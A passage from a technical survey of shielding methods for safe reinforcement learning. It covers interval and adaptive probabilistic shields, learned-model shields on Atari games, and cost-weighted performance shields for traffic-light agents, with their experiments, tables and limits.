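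Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead bound the total risk, by extending the risk budget to probability intervals. The average of the next budgets must stay within the current budget even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. With the stated confidence, 95% in their experiments, every policy that follows this rule meets the bound in the real environment. As the intervals narrow, the best reward under the shield approaches that of the best safe policy.

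The experiments compared these shields with ones that used plain frequencies, in variants of media streaming, a bomb world and PAC-MAN, with up to 20,000 samples per action. The frequency-based shields often earned high rewards but frequently violated the bound when the number of samples was small or moderate. The interval shields met the bound but earned lower rewards until the samples accumulated. In a PAC-MAN variant with slippery moves, small samples left the intervals too wide to build any shield. The measurements are coarse, with 15 test episodes for each of three training runs, so the proof is better evidence for the bound than the experiments are.

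The method draws the same number of samples for every action in every state, which requires a simulator. Dangerous trials do no harm in simulation, but the simulator's own probabilities can be wrong.

### Blocked actions produce no data

Without a simulator or a large set of records, the shield has to learn from the agent's own experience, but it can block the trials it needs to learn from. After 2 failures in 100 trials, the shield blocks the action, so the agent can't carry out the 1,950 further trials that might show the action to be acceptable. The action then stays blocked even if its true failure probability is 0.02. Before the first trial, every action with an uncertain outcome may look too risky.

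In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), the final shield treats any action missing from the learned model as a violation. This rule would prevent exploration during training, so the method applies it only afterward.

Brorholt and colleagues instead update the shield throughout training. They assume that the designer knows the possible transitions but not their probabilities. In the standard version, the following steps repeat:

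1. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes while the program counts how often each action leads to each next state.
2. The program updates the intervals, and the model checker PRISM calculates the worst-case risk of each action over 100 steps.
3. The new shield takes effect, with a limit of 5% and a fallback for states where no action meets it.

To collect data, the agent deliberately accepts some danger by ignoring the shield on 5% of its steps and picking at random from all actions, including blocked ones. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted random choices to allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. As a result, it missed better routes in two of the five environments.

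The designer can also build an optimistic shield, which uses the most favourable probabilities in the intervals. It would allow the action with 2 failures in 100 trials, because the lower end of the Hoeffding interval is close to zero. This shield permits exploration from the start but blocks an action only after enough failures.

By default, Brorholt and colleagues use linearly updating intervals, which start from a guess and count it as up to ten earlier observations. If the guess runs from almost 0 to 1, then 2 failures in 100 trials give an upper end of (10 + 2) / (10 + 100), or about 0.11. At the same failure rate, the upper end falls below 0.05 after about 320 trials, compared with 2,050 for Hoeffding's margin. But these intervals have no statistical guarantee, so the default version lacks the proven confidence of the offline shields.

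A single estimate can also be too cautious. One version smoothed each frequency by adding nine imaginary observations of every outcome. For an action with two outcomes, the estimated failure probability is then still 9 / 118, or about 0.076, after 100 trials without a failure. In an environment where an ant has to get past a predator, the agent using these estimates almost never left the area around its starting point.

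### How well the adaptive shield worked

Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times. The adaptive shield made the largest difference in the two environments where risky behaviour earns the most reward. On the crossroads, where the agent chooses between a safe and a risky road, unshielded agents learned policies that were unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, even though training penalized violations. With the adaptive shield, no episodes were unsafe. Near the gravity well, the adaptive shield reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 99.2% to 3.9%, close to the 4.5% under a shield with the exact probabilities. But the agent earned an average reward of only 8.27 there under the adaptive shield, compared with 19.86 under the exact one.

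How often the shield should change depends on the environment. Each cell in the table gives the final policy's average reward and its share of unsafe episodes.

| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94 / 12.9% | 14.99 / 10.5% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.72 / 7.0% |
| Ant and predator | −10.74 / 9.7% | −10.46 / 11.0% | 5.27 / 4.5% | 6.06 / 4.0% |
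| Sinkholes | 78.71 / 5.4% | 84.78 / 4.1% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 57.93 / 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12 / 0% | 5.12 / 0% | 5.12 / 0% | 5.12 / 0% |
| Gravity well | −2.32 / 0% | 2.95 / 1.9% | 8.27 / 3.9% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

Frequent updates did badly in the ant's environment, perhaps because the early shields were based on so little data. But they led to the highest rewards in the sinkholes environment, where the agent looks for scattered goals among holes.

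Worst-case probabilities didn't always produce the safest policies. In the aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early on and flew it often, so the route's probability intervals became narrow. Other routes might have been safer, but their wide intervals made them look worse, and the shield kept the agent on the route it had already tested. An optimistic shield let the agent explore more routes.

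### Learning under a changing shield

The convergence proof for a fixed shield doesn't cover an adaptive one. In three of the five environments, Brorholt and colleagues saw the reward drop temporarily after shield updates. The first update had the largest effect. Until then, the shield had relied mostly on its fallback rule, and afterwards it blocked quite different actions.

Learning can still converge if the shield eventually settles. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that Q-learning, the algorithm in these experiments, converges with probability 1 under a changing shield if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, its step sizes shrink at the usual rate, and a further technical assumption holds. It converges to the best policy under the final shield, which may fall well short of the best safe policy if that shield still blocks a safe action for lack of data.

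Shields built from a fixed dataset or from simulator samples avoid this difficulty, since they don't have to change once training begins.

### Simulating the future in a learned model

Interval methods need a finite list of states and a count for every action, which is impractical when the agent sees only camera images or a game screen. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require only labels that mark unsafe states during training. A neural network called DreamerV3 learns to predict how the game will continue, and the program uses these predictions to check each action:

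1. It simulates 512 possible futures that begin with the proposed action and continue with the agent's current policy for 15 steps.
2. Two further networks estimate the danger beyond that point, up to step 30.
3. If at least 99% of the simulated futures are safe, the program executes the action. Otherwise a backup policy, trained only to avoid violations, chooses another.

The aim is to stay safe with probability 0.9, and the stricter test leaves a margin of 0.09 for errors in the estimate. The other shields in this section calculate the risk for an agent that acts as safely as possible afterwards. This shield calculates the risk for the agent's actual policy, so it may reject an action that would be safe if the agent were careful later.

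Goodall and Belardinelli prove how many simulations such an estimate needs. With an exact model, 512 simulations keep the error within 0.09 with about 99.95% confidence. With a learned model, their formula gives only about 75% confidence for the same error and number of simulations, and it assumes that the predictions for each step are off by at most 0.09 / 15 = 0.006 in every state. They also calculate how much data would ensure this accuracy when the states are few enough to count. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next states, ensuring it in one state with 95% confidence takes about 2.9 million trials of each action. For a network that learns from images, nobody can check whether the predictions are this accurate.

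The experiments used five Atari games, with 10 million steps of training in each. The table compares DreamerV3 with and without the shield.

| Game | Violations, unshielded | Violations, shielded | Best score, unshielded | Best score, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
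| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations by between 21% and 97%, and the best scores stayed about the same or rose, probably because avoiding violations also helps win these games. In the racing game Enduro, however, two older algorithms without a shield had fewer violations than the shielded agent. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

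The model, the danger estimates and the backup policy all start untrained, so the shield offers little protection early in training, when the agent makes the most mistakes. Even in the best case, over ten thousand violations remained. That many are harmless in a video game but would rule out training this way on a real drone.

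## Performance shields that weigh cost against interference

The shields described so far act to prevent a bad state or to keep its probability small. A long queue at a traffic light is not such a state. If the agent controlling the light shows green to the road with the shorter queue, it may be making a mistake or reacting to something the shield's model leaves out.

A classical shield blocks exactly those actions that could lead out of the winning region. A performance shield has no such clear rule for when to intervene if, for example, an agent controlling traffic lights makes the average wait slightly longer. The shield would in effect replace the agent if it corrected every imperfect decision, but a light could stay red forever if it corrected none.

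In *Run-time optimization for learned controllers through quantitative games*, Avni, Bloem and colleagues (2019) described a performance shield that checks each action after the agent has chosen it. The shield minimises a long-run cost of the system's behaviour plus an interference cost for changing the agent's action. They assumed that the agent performs well on average but has no worst-case guarantee, so the shield should leave most of the agent's actions alone.

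### Modelling a road junction

The shield uses a small MDP of a junction where cars queue from the north, east, south and west. A state records the length of each queue, but counts any queue of more than k cars as k. With k = 5, a junction with 3, 6, 3 and 1 cars waiting is in the state (3, 5, 3, 1). The two actions are green for the north–south road and green for the east–west road.

At each step, one car leaves each queue that has green, and then at most one car joins each of the four queues. If the north–south road has green in (3, 5, 3, 1), the queues first shrink to (2, 5, 2, 1). If cars then arrive from the north and east, the next state is (3, 5, 2, 1), because the eastern queue is already at its limit. In the basic model, a car joins each queue with probability 0.5, so each of the 16 combinations of arrivals has probability 1/16.

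To model rush hour, the designer changes the arrival probabilities. If cars arrive with probability 0.8 each from the north and south and 0.3 each from the east and west, the chance that cars arrive from only the north and south is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.31. In the basic model it is 0.0625.

The junction is busy even in the basic model, because an average of two cars arrive per step and at most two leave. Without the limit k, the queues would tend to grow forever.

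### Behaviour cost and interference cost

The behaviour cost assigns a number to each step, based on the state and the executed action. Avni and colleagues describe several versions for the junction. One is the length of the longest queue. Another, which they used in most experiments, is the imbalance, or the difference between the numbers of cars waiting on the north–south and east–west roads. The table compares the two versions in four states.

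| Cars from north, east, south, west | Longest queue | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 5, 3, 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 4, 1, 5, 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |

The imbalance is zero when the junction is empty and when it is completely full. It measures whether the two roads get a fair share of green time, so a shield that minimises it can reduce congestion only indirectly.

The simplest interference cost is 1 when the shield changes the agent's action and 0 when it doesn't, so its long-run average is the share of steps at which the shield interferes.

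Some costs depend on what happened earlier. For example, a designer may want to discourage lights from switching too often, or the shield from taking over for long periods. Such costs can be expressed with a weighted automaton, which is a finite automaton whose transitions carry numbers. The automaton reads events one at a time, and the number on each transition it takes is the cost of that step. The value of the whole sequence is the long-run average cost, which is the limit of (c₁ + … + cₙ) / n as n grows, where cᵢ is the cost of step i.

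An automaton for the behaviour cost reads pairs of a state and an executed action, while one for the interference cost reads pairs of a proposed action and an executed one. Suppose the interference cost is 1 for a single change and 2 for each further change in a row. The automaton then needs two states to record whether the shield changed the previous action. Three changes in a row have a total cost of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, compared with 3 for three separate changes. The designer can also leave out a transition, for example to forbid the shield from changing two actions in a row.

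### The game between the agent and the shield

In the safety game behind a classical shield, the environment is the opponent. Avni and colleagues describe the environment by probabilities and make the agent the opponent. A position in their game records the state of the junction and the current states of both automata. Each round has three moves:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The shield keeps the action or replaces it. The automata determine the cost of the round, which is λ times the interference cost plus 1 − λ times the behaviour cost, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1.
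3. Chance determines which cars arrive, and this gives the next position.

The agent tries to maximize the expected long-run average of these costs, and the shield tries to minimize it.

Suppose the queues are (4, 1, 5, 0), the agent proposes green for the east–west road, and λ = 0.4. Replacing the action adds an immediate interference cost of 0.4. The expected imbalance at the next step is 8.5 if the shield keeps the action and 6 if it gives green to the north–south road instead. The difference of 2.5 reduces the behaviour cost by 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5, which already exceeds the interference cost after one step. A complete solution of the game also counts the effects on all later steps.

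Treating the agent as an opponent lets the designer build the shield without knowing anything about the agent. The agent may be a neural network that nobody can analyse, and it may contain errors that appear only in unusual traffic. The optimal value of the game bounds the average cost in the model whatever the agent does, so the same shield works for any agent, including one that engineers later retrain or replace.

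The assumption is also unrealistic, as Avni and colleagues acknowledge, since the agent and the shield usually have similar goals. When the shield decides whether a correction justifies the interference, it assumes that the agent will keep making the most harmful proposals. It may therefore correct a small mistake that a competent agent would have fixed at the next step.

*Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (2020) describes how to construct a controller that always satisfies a given specification and otherwise follows a learned controller as closely as possible. The construction rewards agreement with the learned controller and doesn't measure performance. This simplifies the problem, but it helps only if the learned controller performs well. If the learned controller leaves the light red for too long, the new controller will copy that fault unless the specification rules it out.

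### Why a lookup table is enough

Avni and colleagues prove that the shield has an optimal strategy that always makes the same decision in the same position. The finished shield is therefore a table that lists the action to execute for each combination of junction state, pair of automaton states and proposed action. Using it takes one lookup per step.

This is partly because a long-run average doesn't depend on any finite number of early steps, so the shield's problem is the same after any two histories that end in the same position. Under a bound on total risk, however, earlier choices use up some of the permitted risk, so the shield has to keep track of them.

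Proving that one fixed action per position is enough takes more work. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, discuss the corresponding theorem for mean-payoff games, in which two players move along the edges of a graph and compete over the long-run average cost. These games have no chance moves, so if both players use fixed strategies, the play eventually repeats a single cycle, and the value of the play is that cycle's average cost. By the theorem, neither player can do better with a strategy that remembers the past or chooses at random. More general theorems cover games with chance moves, such as the shield's.

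The size of the table is the number of MDP states times the number of states of each automaton times the number of actions. With four queues that each have six possible values, one-state automata and two actions, the table has 6⁴ × 2 = 2,592 entries. Avni and colleagues report this size for k = 6, but their definition would then allow seven values per queue, from 0 to 6, which gives 4,802 entries. Their shield took up about 60 kilobytes, and the agent took up 3 megabytes.

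The table grows quickly as the model becomes more detailed. Counting up to 20 cars per queue would require 388,962 entries. A joint shield for two junctions with six values per queue would need 6⁸ × 4, or about 6.7 million entries. Avni and colleagues avoided this by computing a shield for one junction and installing a copy at each of the others.

These copies don't communicate. In the model, cars arrive independently at random, but in a city many come from the neighbouring junction in groups when its light turns green. A local shield can't account for these groups, so it may interrupt a sequence of green lights that the agent has coordinated across junctions.

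### Why the two costs become one

Avni and colleagues combine the costs using a weight λ, though a designer might prefer to keep them separate and ask, for example, for the lowest imbalance the shield can achieve while changing at most 5% of actions. They give three reasons for combining them. First, λ is useful in itself because it lets the designer express how good the agent is. Second, in 2019 nobody knew a general algorithm for games with chance moves and two separate long-run averages. Third, games with two separate averages can require unlimited memory even without chance moves.

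A shield that must limit average interference and average behaviour cost separately can need infinite memory. Suppose a system can stay in one of two modes. Each step in the first mode has an interference cost of 1 and a behaviour cost of 0, and the second mode reverses these costs. Switching modes adds to both. To average exactly 0.5 on both costs, the system must spend half its time in each mode while the share of steps with a switch approaches zero. It must therefore stay in each mode for longer and longer periods, which it cannot count with finite memory. If the two costs are combined into a single weighted cost, the system can stay in whichever mode has the lower one.

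When the costs are combined, the designer knows less about each one. If the optimal average combined cost is v, the average behaviour cost is at most v / (1 − λ), and the average interference cost is at most v / λ. Both bounds can be much higher than the actual costs, because each is reached only when the other cost is zero.

### How λ affects the shield

To see what λ does, suppose a traffic light is stuck on red for a farm road. One car arrives at each step, and a single green step lets all the waiting cars through. The behaviour cost is the length of the queue, capped at five, and each interference has a cost of 1. Traffic on the other road doesn't matter.

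If the shield turns the light green whenever the queue reaches n cars, the queue grows from 1 to n and then starts again. Each cycle has n steps and one interference, so the average cost is λ/n + (1 − λ)(n + 1)/2. If the shield never interferes, the model's queue stays at five and the average cost is 5(1 − λ).

| When the shield turns the light green | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
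| At 1 car | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| At 2 cars | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| At 3 cars | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| At 4 cars | 1.150 | 0.700 | 0.475 | 0.363 |
| At 5 cars | 1.320 | 0.760 | 0.480 | 0.340 |
| Never | 2.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The best shield acts at two cars when λ = 0.6, at three when λ = 0.8 and at four when λ = 0.9. When λ = 0.95, it never acts, and the farm road stays blocked.

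With λ = 0.8, the best average is 0.667. This guarantees only that the queue averages at most 0.667 / 0.2, or about 3.3 cars, and that the shield interferes in at most 83% of steps. The queue actually averages 2 cars, and the shield interferes in 33% of steps.

The blocked road at λ = 0.95 results partly from the limit on the queue. The real queue would keep growing, but the cost in the model stops rising at five cars. If the model counted up to ten, never interfering would cost 0.5 per step, and the best shield would act at six cars, at a cost of 0.333. A designer who chooses a small k to keep the table short may therefore get a shield that leaves a road permanently blocked.

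### The traffic experiments of 2019

Avni and colleagues tested their shields in the traffic simulator SUMO. The agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, and in most tests it controlled two junctions. Its input was the number of cars on each approach road and their accumulated waiting time. It trained for about an hour and a half to reduce both the number of waiting cars and their total waiting time. Avni and colleagues applied the shields only after training.

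To compare results, they measured the total waiting time of all cars in the city, which was the cost that mattered to the designer. The shields minimised a different cost, which for most of them was the imbalance at a single junction.

#### Different values of λ

When traffic was similar to that in training, the shield changed well under 10% of the actions for most values of λ. At λ = 0.5 and above, it never interfered, so the results were the same as for the agent without a shield.

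When λ was small, the shield interfered more often and the waiting time rose. Avni and colleagues expected this, because the shield's model is much simpler than what the agent had learned. They were surprised that some intermediate values, such as 0.4, made the waiting time shorter than with the agent alone. The agent evidently made some mistakes even in familiar traffic, and a moderate penalty for interfering let the shield correct enough of them without overruling too many good decisions.

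#### Unfamiliar traffic

The shield helped more in traffic that the agent had not seen in training. For a rush-hour test, Avni and colleagues greatly increased the traffic on the north–south road and penalized the shield more heavily for cars waiting there. The waiting time fell for most values of λ below 0.7.

They could also have raised the arrival probabilities in the shield's model to match the rush hour, but they found that changing the charges worked better. So a more accurate traffic model didn't produce the best shield, possibly because the imbalance was only a proxy for waiting time and the higher charges made it a better one.

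#### Differences between agents

Another test used a main road crossed by two farm roads. Avni and colleagues trained agents on six traffic mixes, in which between 65% and 90% of the cars stayed on the main road. They then tested each agent on all six mixes, with and without a shield computed for λ = 0.4.

Without a shield, performance depended heavily on the training data. The agent trained with 90% of cars on the main road outperformed the agent trained with 65% in every traffic mix, even the 65% mix. The shield consistently improved performance and made the gap between the best and worst agents much smaller in every mix.

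An engineer with little experience of training could benefit from this. However, an agent that performs worse than another on the traffic it was trained on has probably not learned very well, so the shield has plenty to improve. Avni and colleagues call their training procedure simple, and their experiments don't show how much a shield would add to a highly optimised agent.

#### A frozen light

One agent had trained on traffic with too little variety. It performed well for about half of a simulation, then reached a state in which the light on the main road stayed red. The number of waiting cars rose sharply, and traffic in the city came to a standstill. With a shield, traffic kept flowing, and the shield changed only 20 actions in the whole simulation.

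The usual shield against imbalance corrected the frozen light, although nobody had designed it to detect one, because a road that never gets a green light soon produces a large imbalance. A few corrections got the agent out of the state in which it was stuck. The designer didn't have to find the error beforehand, which would have been difficult because it would not have appeared in a shorter simulation.

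#### New goals without retraining

Avni and colleagues also used shields to add goals the agent had never trained for. To give priority to buses, they changed the model so that each number in the state was the position of a bus in its queue, or 0 if there was no bus. In state (0, 3, 0, 1), a bus was third in line from the east and another was first in line from the west. The cost at each step was the sum of these numbers, here 4. Lower values of λ made buses wait less and other traffic wait longer, so the designer could use λ to set how much priority buses got.

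In a network of four junctions, an agent that minimised waiting time across the whole city let queues build up at individual junctions. Local shields against imbalance prevented this. Retraining the agent for either goal might also have worked, but it would have taken longer and could have changed other parts of its behaviour.

### How hard the games are to solve

Avni and colleagues solved their games by strategy iteration. The program starts with an arbitrary lookup table and calculates how the most harmful agent would respond. It then changes the entries where another action would give a lower cost, and repeats both steps until no change lowers the cost. Each repetition takes polynomial time. The number of repetitions is exponential in the worst case but usually small. Computing the traffic shields took minutes.

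In 2019 the best known algorithms for these games took exponential time in the worst case, though the problem is unlikely to be NP-hard. It belongs to both NP and coNP, which means there is always either a short proof that a given average cost is achievable or a short proof that it isn't.

This changed in October 2026, when Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, proved that such games can be solved in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Around the same time, OpenAI published quasipolynomial algorithms for these games in a collection of mathematics preprints.

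Soleymani and Farina's algorithm solves a system of equations for the values of the positions in a related game with discounted costs, where each value depends on those of the positions that can follow. Repeatedly recalculating all the values from an initial guess also solves such a system, but can take exponentially many rounds. The new algorithm starts with a cube that contains the solution, with one dimension for each unknown value. In each round, it shortens every side by an eighth while keeping the solution inside. To decide which end of a side to cut, it solves problems with at most half as many unknowns and combines many weak answers by majority vote.

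No polynomial-time algorithm for solving the shield's game was known as of October 2026. Dorfman and Zwick describe whether one exists as a major open problem even for games without chance moves, which are a special case.

They also show that knowing the lowest achievable average cost from every position doesn't make it any easier, up to polynomial factors, to find a strategy that achieves it. Mamino had proved a similar result for games with chance moves. With probabilistic shields, by contrast, a program that has calculated the minimal risks can find the safest action in each state by comparing a few numbers.

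Checking a finished table is much easier. Once the shield's strategy is fixed, only the agent has choices left, so the game becomes an MDP. Linear programming can then find, in polynomial time, the highest average cost that any agent could cause. An engineer could use this to confirm a shield's guarantee, however it was computed.

Worst-case complexity is also a poor guide to how long typical games take to solve. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) shows that a variant of strategy iteration takes polynomial time on average after small random changes to the input. The proof covers only games without chance moves, but it helps explain why strategy iteration is so fast in practice. For a designer, the number of states is probably a more serious obstacle than the lack of a polynomial algorithm.

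### The real cost and the choice of λ

The shield is optimal only for the costs and the MDP that the designer supplies. Avni and colleagues assume no formal relation between the MDP and the real junction, so a bound on the average cost in the model implies no bound on the average cost at the real junction. Their simulations suggest that the imbalance is a useful substitute for waiting time, but a full junction can have no imbalance while many cars wait.

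The choice of λ is just as hard to justify in advance. Avni and colleagues suggest a high value for a good agent and a low value for a poor one. Their suggestion doesn't specify a number, and the value at which the shield stopped interfering varied between their tests. In practice, a designer has to compute shields for several values of λ and compare them in a simulator.

A value of λ also has no meaning without the scale of the two costs. An interference is worthwhile if it reduces the total future behaviour cost by more than λ / (1 − λ). At λ = 0.5 this threshold is 1, which could mean one car, one second or one full queue. Measuring waiting time in seconds instead of minutes makes the behaviour cost 60 times as large, so the same λ gives a shield that interferes far more readily.

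The experiments seem to have used a different scale from the one in the definitions. Suppose an agent always shows green to the east–west road, in the basic model with at most five cars per queue. The northern and southern queues fill up, the other two contain an average of one car between them, and the average imbalance is 9. At λ = 0.5, a shield that never interferes would therefore have an average cost of 4.5 per step. A shield that imposed its own choice at every step would have a cost of at most 0.5 for interference plus half the remaining imbalance. This total is below 4.5 as long as the average imbalance is below 8, and giving green to the busier road would keep it well below that. The optimal shield should therefore still interfere at λ = 0.5, but the reported one did not. Someone who reuses the value of 0.4 with the costs as defined may get a very different shield.

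### What an average leaves open

A bound on the long-run average doesn't limit any single event. A city could come to a standstill for its first hour, or its first week, without changing the average over an infinite run. A low average can also include one very long wait if enough short waits offset it. The guarantee concerns the expected average, so some runs may be worse than the bound.

The same applies when the designer expresses a strict rule as a cost. Suppose an emergency vehicle should always get a green light, and each step without one incurs a cost of 1. An average cost of zero means only that the share of steps with a violation tends to zero, so violations can still occur, and a single one may be fatal.

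Rules of this kind belong in a classical shield or in the structure of the game. If the designer removes every move that breaks the rule, the shield has to choose among the remaining moves, and λ affects only that choice. The rule must still be achievable, since a traffic light can't show green to two ambulances on crossing roads at the same time.

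## Changing a performance shield while it runs

The traffic-light shields of 2019 evaluate each correction by its predicted effect on future queues, so they depend on the designer's estimates of how many cars will arrive on each road. If an accident sends the highway's traffic through side streets, these estimates are wrong. The shield may then overrule good decisions because it predicts queues that would never form, and it may let queues grow where it predicts few cars. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that keeps updating the model and regularly replaces the shield.

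### Treating the agent as part of the environment

Pranger and colleagues model the agent probabilistically, like the traffic, rather than as an opponent. Each state of their model contains the lengths of the four queues and the agent's current command. The shield decides which road gets green, and chance then determines the next queue lengths and the agent's next command. Because only the shield makes choices, the game becomes an MDP. The shield still minimises a weighted sum of behaviour cost and interference cost.

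The table gives the time needed to compute a shield for one junction, with the same cut-off on all four queues and a time limit of 900 seconds.

| Longest queue in the model | Game, seconds | MDP, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 14.3 | 0.079 |
| 8 | 377 | 0.124 |
| 9 | 632 | 0.158 |
| 10 | over 900 | 0.224 |
| 20 | over 900 | 2.997 |

At a cut-off of 8, solving the MDP is about 3,000 times as fast as solving the game. The game requires strategies for both the agent and the shield, while the MDP requires only the shield's. The two programs also use different algorithms, which may explain some of the difference in speed.

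The faster method loses the guarantee against every possible agent. In the earlier example, where one car arrives on the farm road at each step, the shield from the game with λ = 0.9 turns the light green at four cars. If the model instead describes an agent that gives the farm road green at a random half of all steps, never interfering has an average cost of 0.194 per step, while the best shield that does interfere has a cost of 0.198. The optimal shield therefore does nothing, which is reasonable as long as the agent will probably clear the queue at the next step. But if the agent later gets stuck on red, the road stays blocked until the estimates change and the program computes another shield.

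In a comparison by Pranger and colleagues, the shields from MDPs performed as well as those from games.

### Updating the probabilities

For each state and action, the program keeps a weight for every possible next state. The estimated probability of a next state is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. The weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities. After each transition, the program multiplies all the weights for that state and action by a discount d below 1, then adds 1 to the weight of the state that followed.

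In an example from the paper, each of the four queues can grow by one car, shrink by one or stay the same, and the agent's next command can be green for either road. This gives 3⁴ × 2 = 162 possible next states. All the weights start at 1, so each next state has a probability of 1/162, or about 0.006. Suppose d = 0.9, one car from the north and one from the south are waiting, and both leave on green while nothing else changes. The weight of this outcome becomes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, and the other 161 weights fall to 0.9. The estimated probability of the outcome rises to 1.9 / (161 × 0.9 + 1.9), or about 0.013, while each of the others stays at about 0.006.

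The discount d reduces the weight of old traffic observations. With d = 0.9, an observation's weight falls to 0.9ⁿ after n further visits to the same state and action, and the total weight approaches 1 / (1 − d) = 10. The estimate reflects roughly the last ten visits, so it never settles completely, even if the traffic stays the same. Pranger and colleagues used d = 0.3 in their main experiment. By the same formula, the latest observation then has about 70% of the total weight. Other values of d made little difference to waiting times.

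A bigger problem is that each observation updates the weights for only one state and action. With a cut-off of 3 on each queue, the model has 4⁴ × 2 = 512 states with two actions each, so it needs 1,024 sets of weights. A program that makes one observation per second can update at most 500 of them in 500 seconds. With a cut-off of 10, there are 58,564 sets, and most of the model would still be based on the old traffic. Pranger and colleagues acknowledge that data for individual states are sparse and suggest detecting changes from the average queue lengths instead. This could also save the program from computing a new shield when nothing has changed.

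The program also corrects each road's limit on queue length, since a low limit can leave a road blocked. It records the longest queue on each road and raises the limit if that queue exceeded it. It then builds a new model and computes a new shield.

### Traffic tests of 2020

Pranger and colleagues tested the method in the SUMO simulator. At a single junction, the agent was a timer that gave each road a green light for 20 seconds in turn. After 500 of the 6,000 simulated seconds, traffic shifted so that 65% of arriving cars were on the east–west road, and waiting times under the timer rose sharply. The behaviour cost was the difference between the longest queues on the two roads, and each correction had a cost of 5, 7 or 9. After the first 1,000 seconds, the program computed a new shield every 500 seconds.

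All three shields reduced the waiting time by orders of magnitude, but those with a higher interference cost took longer to start working. The cut-offs began at 3, so the model couldn't represent an imbalance above 3, and a correction with a cost of 9 was rarely worthwhile. The shields began to interfere as the program raised the cut-offs. With an interference cost of 5, the cut-off for the eastern queue reached 11 after 4,500 seconds. In the end, all three shields performed equally well and interfered equally often.

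A second test used part of Helsinki's road network, with shields at six junctions. The simulation blocked a section of the highway for 5,000 seconds, which forced cars onto smaller roads. The traffic lights were optimised for normal highway traffic, and without shields the roads became congested. The shields adapted quickly and again reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude.

The timer was easy to improve on because it ignored the traffic. Pranger and colleagues left tests with deep reinforcement learning agents to future work, so these results don't show how much an adaptive shield would help an agent that already responds to queues.

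### Requirements with no deadline

A liveness requirement is a requirement that something eventually happens, such as a delivery drone reaching its destination. If the drone had a 30-minute deadline, a shield could count the minutes and treat a missed deadline as a bad state. Without a deadline, no finite delay proves a violation, because a drone that has circled for an hour may still arrive. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that any intervention may therefore be premature, since the agent might have met the requirement by itself later. But if the shield never intervenes, the requirement may never be met.

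Sometimes a shield only needs to keep the goal reachable, such as by blocking detours that would drain the battery. According to the survey, this works if the agent eventually tries every allowed action, as agents that explore at random do. But this can take a very long time. Suppose the drone's policy is to circle, but on 5% of steps it picks one of four directions at random. If it needs three particular moves in a row to leave the circle, the chance of making them is 0.0125³, or about one in 512,000.

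The method in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* also only keeps goals reachable, but it can change the shield's assumptions when events contradict them. Updating probabilities can't do this, because it leaves the list of possible transitions unchanged. In one test, a mine pump had to run after high water and stay off after methane appeared. The shield's assumptions ruled out high water and methane occurring together. When they did, the program changed the first rule so that the pump need not run while methane is present, and computed a new shield. High water also always had to clear eventually. No shield can ensure this if methane may stay forever, so the designers had to add the assumption that methane-free periods keep returning.

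The agents with the adaptive shield followed the repaired rules in every evaluation run. A fixed shield that enforced both original rules failed in every run because the rules contradicted each other once water and methane appeared together.

### Increasing the pressure on the agent

A shield can intervene gradually. The post-shield in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) makes actions that lead towards the goal more likely the longer the agent avoids them. It is designed for agents that pick actions at random according to learned probabilities.

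The shield relies on a strategy template, which a program computes from the graph of possible transitions. The program needs neither the transition probabilities nor the agent's rewards. The template sets three conditions:

- The agent must never take an unsafe action.
- The agent may take a "co-live" action only a finite number of times, because repeating it forever would violate the requirement.
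- If the agent keeps returning to states where it could take an action from a "live group", it must keep taking such actions. These are the actions that make progress.

Any agent that meets these conditions satisfies the requirement. The template doesn't specify when the agent makes progress, so it leaves the agent more freedom than a single strategy would.

At each step, the shield changes the agent's probabilities as follows. Here γ is an enforcement parameter, unrelated to the discount on rewards.

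1. It sets the probability of every unsafe action to 0.
2. For each co-live action, it subtracts γ times the number of times the agent has taken that action.
3. For each action in a live group, it adds γ times the number of opportunities the agent has missed since it last took an action from the group.
4. It replaces negative values with 0 and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again.

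Suppose that each time the drone passes a certain crossing, its policy is to circle back with probability 0.9 and head for its destination with probability 0.1. After c missed opportunities, the shield lowers the probability of circling to 0.9 / (1 + γc). The table shows the effect with θ = 0.05.

| γ | Chance that the drone is still circling after 10 visits | Missed opportunities before it must head for its destination |
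|---|---|---|
| No shield | 35% | no limit |
| 0.01 | 23% | 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 170 |
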